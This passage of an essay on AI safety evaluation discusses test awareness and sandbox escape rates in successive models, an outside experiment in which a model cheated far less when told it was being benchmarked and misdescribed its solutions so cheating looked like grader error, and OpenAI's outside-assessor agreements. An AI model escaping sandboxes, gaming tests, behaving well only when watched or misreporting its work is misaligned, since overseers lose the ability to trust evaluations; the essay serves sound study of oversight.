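Between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, escapes became much rarer while test awareness became more common. The models may have improved, or they may have got better at noticing that somebody was checking. A rough calculation helps to weigh these explanations. Let *a* be the share of scenarios in which the model is aware of the test. The measured escape rate is then

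r = a · r_aware + (1 − a) · r_unaware.

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 never escaped when it was aware of being tested, and that it was aware in 43% of sandbox scenarios, as in the audit. Its escape rate in the remaining scenarios would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, still far below the 21% for Mythos 5.1. To explain the whole difference, the model would have to have been aware in about 85% of scenarios. So the improvement is probably largely real, unless the model recognised the sandbox much more often than the audits. That is possible, because a task that can only be solved by escaping may look artificial. Measuring awareness and escapes in the same runs would be more reliable than this estimate.

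The awareness score also doesn't measure how awareness changed the model's behavior. A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully, but it might equally treat the consequences as unreal and take more risks. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect on Mythos 5.2. Without one, readers can't tell whether to adjust the company's other results up or down, or by how much.

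One outside experiment directly estimated, in a single case, how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told it is being tested. The experiment used Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat, then added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with cheating falling from 57% to 53%.

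This work is tentative. It was done in a couple of days, and peralice chose the change of wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests, but a drop of 27 percentage points is still too large to ignore. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than its predecessor without the added line, which again suggests some real improvement. However, peralice found that a few of the apparently good results came from the model's false descriptions of its solutions. These descriptions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which at first made the grader's findings of cheating look like mistakes.

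Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and presented its argument as a list of changes from the previous assessment. The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that the model's stronger abilities weakened some of the evidence against both pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic considered its conclusions well enough supported to hold despite this. The commentary accepts the rating for now, but warns that if each assessment covers only the changes, an argument could remain in use after many small losses of evidence have made it untenable.

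It also asks what result in Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity tests would have changed the company's mind. The same question applies to the awareness rates, which rose from 32% to 43% across models that Anthropic released. The readings could affect release decisions if the company fixed in advance a rate, or better, an effect on behaviour, that would delay a release. At present they are a reason for uncertainty, and the decision depends on how people judge the remaining evidence.

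### Why developers have held models back

None of these assessments shows a developer releasing or withholding a model mainly because of a scan. The most prominent case of withholding was Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, recounts that Anthropic kept the model from general release because it could have given attackers previously unknown ways to break into most of the world's important software, and offered it to cybersecurity firms so they could fix the flaws first. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Amodei says the company had models of this class in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse.

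That decision concerned what people could do with the model, which Anthropic could demonstrate by having it find vulnerabilities. The model would have been just as dangerous in an attacker's hands even if a scan had proved it perfectly obedient. OpenAI's 2026 decision to pause access to its long-running model did concern the model's own conduct, but it was based on misbehaviour during internal use.

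This pattern fits Redwood Research's expectation that costly decisions will need behavioural evidence. It also arises because scans have so far mostly helped people interpret other evidence. A tool used that way will seldom be the main basis for a decision, even when it is reliable.

### Outsiders at OpenAI

So far, developers have done most of this scanning on their own models. That may begin to change at OpenAI. After Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. The terms below come from thezvi's account, which quotes the company and the assessors.

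| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
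| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, no public results on models used only internally |

Depending on the task, assessors can receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records. METR, for example, can sample versions of the model from different points in the training run. This is much more access than an outside tester gets by chatting with a finished product, and a serious scan would require some of it.

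Of the four assessments, only Goodfire's is built around the model's internals. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI with the company's own interpretability software, but their findings will go mainly to the people training the models, who will use them to make improvements. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. It could make the models safer, but it is a weak form of independent verification. Goodfire's readings would be better final evidence if OpenAI kept some of them out of the improvement process.

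Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim supports the third, because finding no attempts means little if attempts would go undetected. Apollo also has the clearest publication rights. OpenAI may remove confidential material from the reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

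Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. A reader could then learn that information is missing, but not what it is.

Critics argue that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack conversations, can speak only to certain people, and will not check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, described auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. thezvi shares much of this criticism but welcomes the agreements as a first step, provided the next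 ones go further.

OpenAI had called in September 2026 for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This moves the decision to before release, when a model may already be working inside the company but is still changing. OpenAI says the new assessments complement its safety cases, and it wants evidence from its behaviour-testing auditor agents at their core. Neither that plan nor the four agreements require a reading of the model's internals before a run can continue.

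Internals could still be especially useful at that stage, because a partly trained model has little or no record of real use, which was Anthropic's main evidence for Mythos Preview. But training keeps changing the weights, so Goodfire would have to repeat its readings throughout the run and show each time that its tools still worked on the new version.
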